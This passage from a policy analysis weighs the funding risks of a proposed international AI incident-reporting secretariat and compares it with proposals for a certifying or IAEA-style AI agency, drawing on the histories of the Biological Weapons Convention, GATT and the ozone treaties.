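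Suppose Singapore paid half the cash and five other governments paid a tenth each, or $192,500. Developers would pay only for their own staff and equipment, so none could buy influence over warnings about its models. Including offices, duty officers and registry work, Singapore would contribute about $1.3 million, a third of the total cost.

If Singapore left, $962,500 in cash would remain. The incident lead, the security engineer and the secure systems would cost $900,000, leaving $62,500 for everything else.

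| Service | If Singapore left |
| --- | --- |
| Urgent notices | Continue, but the British and Canadian duty officers would need 12-hour shifts |
| Contact list | The incident lead would maintain it, with fewer checks |
| Comparison of incident reports | Continues if other governments leave their analysts in place |
| Test registry | Continues if the testing specialists stay |
| Exercises and travel grants | Stop |
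| Director's work, including recruiting new members | Stops unless a government lends a replacement |

Besides having money problems, the office would lose its legal identity and the protection for its files. Members should therefore choose a reserve host at the start and agree on how to transfer the records. The year's notice would give them time to carry out the transfer, but the cash reserve would last only about five weeks.

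A government that paid less could do more damage to a particular service by leaving. If the United Kingdom supplied both testing specialists and then recalled them, the registry would have nobody qualified to compare methods. *Safer together* warns about relying too heavily on partners for critical work, since a political dispute can end the cooperation. For this reason, no government should supply both specialists or both analysts.

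### What would a funded agency add?

More ambitious proposals would give an international body authority over AI safety standards. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries. Governments would agree on minimum standards, and each country's regulator would apply them to its companies. The organisation would check whether the country's oversight met the standards.

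Trade restrictions would give governments a reason to meet the certification standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. If certification required a country to pass such laws, members would have to impose the restrictions to keep their own access to the market.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) described an agency closer to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would set safety standards, monitor companies and data centres, and help countries share the benefits of AI. In time, its inspectors could visit data centres. Under a supporting agreement, countries without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips.

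Critics of the nuclear comparison have argued that governments do not agree on the risks of AI and that software is harder to inspect than nuclear material. Belfield replied that evaluations would provide evidence about the risks and that training the largest models requires huge, visible data centres. He acknowledged that the plan would make much less sense if developers could build frontier models with less computing power or spread the training across many sites.

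Certifying countries would probably cost less than inspecting companies. The Financial Action Task Force, on which Trager and colleagues' proposal is partly based, spends about €14.3 million a year and borrows assessors from governments. An agency that tested AI models with its own staff might need a budget closer to the British institute's $90 million, which is more than 40 times the pilot's cash budget. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a regular budget of more than €400 million, but an AI agency would have far fewer sites to inspect.

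Many of the tasks that a small secretariat could not do would not require a global agency either:

| Task | Could the pilot do it? | Authority needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass on warnings and keep contact details | Yes | None |
| List tests and compare the reports it receives | Yes | None |
| Obtain a report that a developer wants to hide | No | A national reporting law |
| Check a report against a developer's logs | Only with the developer's consent | A national regulator with power to inspect |
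| Test an unreleased model | Only with the developer's consent | A national law or a contract |
| Set standards that bind every country | No | A treaty or matching national laws |
| Verify that rival states enforce the standards | No | International certification or inspection |
| Penalise a state that does not comply | No | Agreed trade restrictions |

International authority matters most for the last three tasks. Neither the United States nor China would accept the other's word that its regulators were enforcing a limit on dangerous models, and a secretariat that received only voluntary reports could not settle that dispute.

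### Would a weak body delay a stronger one?

A small secretariat could make it easier for governments to avoid creating an agency. After a serious incident, a minister could cite the secretariat as proof that governments had acted. Developers that feared regulation could support the secretariat because it made an agency less likely. Meanwhile, the few officials who understood the subject could end up spending their time on forms and exercises.

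The Biological Weapons Convention offers some support for this worry. Negotiations on verifying compliance collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Member states created the small support unit in 2006, and the convention still has no formal verification. The unit may have made the lack of verification easier to tolerate, though it came too late to have caused the collapse.

Adan, Guest and Araujo argue that a small secretariat would not rule out a larger one, because secretariats of international organisations have expanded before. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade took effect in 1948 as a provisional arrangement, with staff borrowed from a commission that was preparing a larger trade organisation. That organisation never opened, but 47 years later the agreement led to the World Trade Organization, which has a formal system for settling disputes. A secretariat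 for AI would need to develop much faster.

The ozone agreements developed much faster. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, but governments agreed to limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later. Scientists had found strong evidence of the damage, and governments could name the chemicals they needed to control. Governments have no comparable agreement on which AI capabilities or practices to limit.

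Belfield points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. This shows that an agency's powers can expand. But the IAEA had a treaty and assured funding from the beginning, so its history is weaker evidence that an office relying on donations and borrowed staff will become an inspectorate.

A secretariat seems more likely to help than to delay a stronger agency, because the main obstacle to such an agency is disagreement between governments, which would exist without a secretariat too. The pilot could supply evidence for stronger powers. Each year it should publish how many incidents became public without being reported to the secretariat, how long victims waited for a warning and how often developers refused to provide information. If half of the known incidents had never been reported, governments would have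 a specific reason to make reporting compulsory.

The pilot should also end after two years unless members vote to renew it. Governments would then have to look at the results before they could keep citing the office as evidence of progress.
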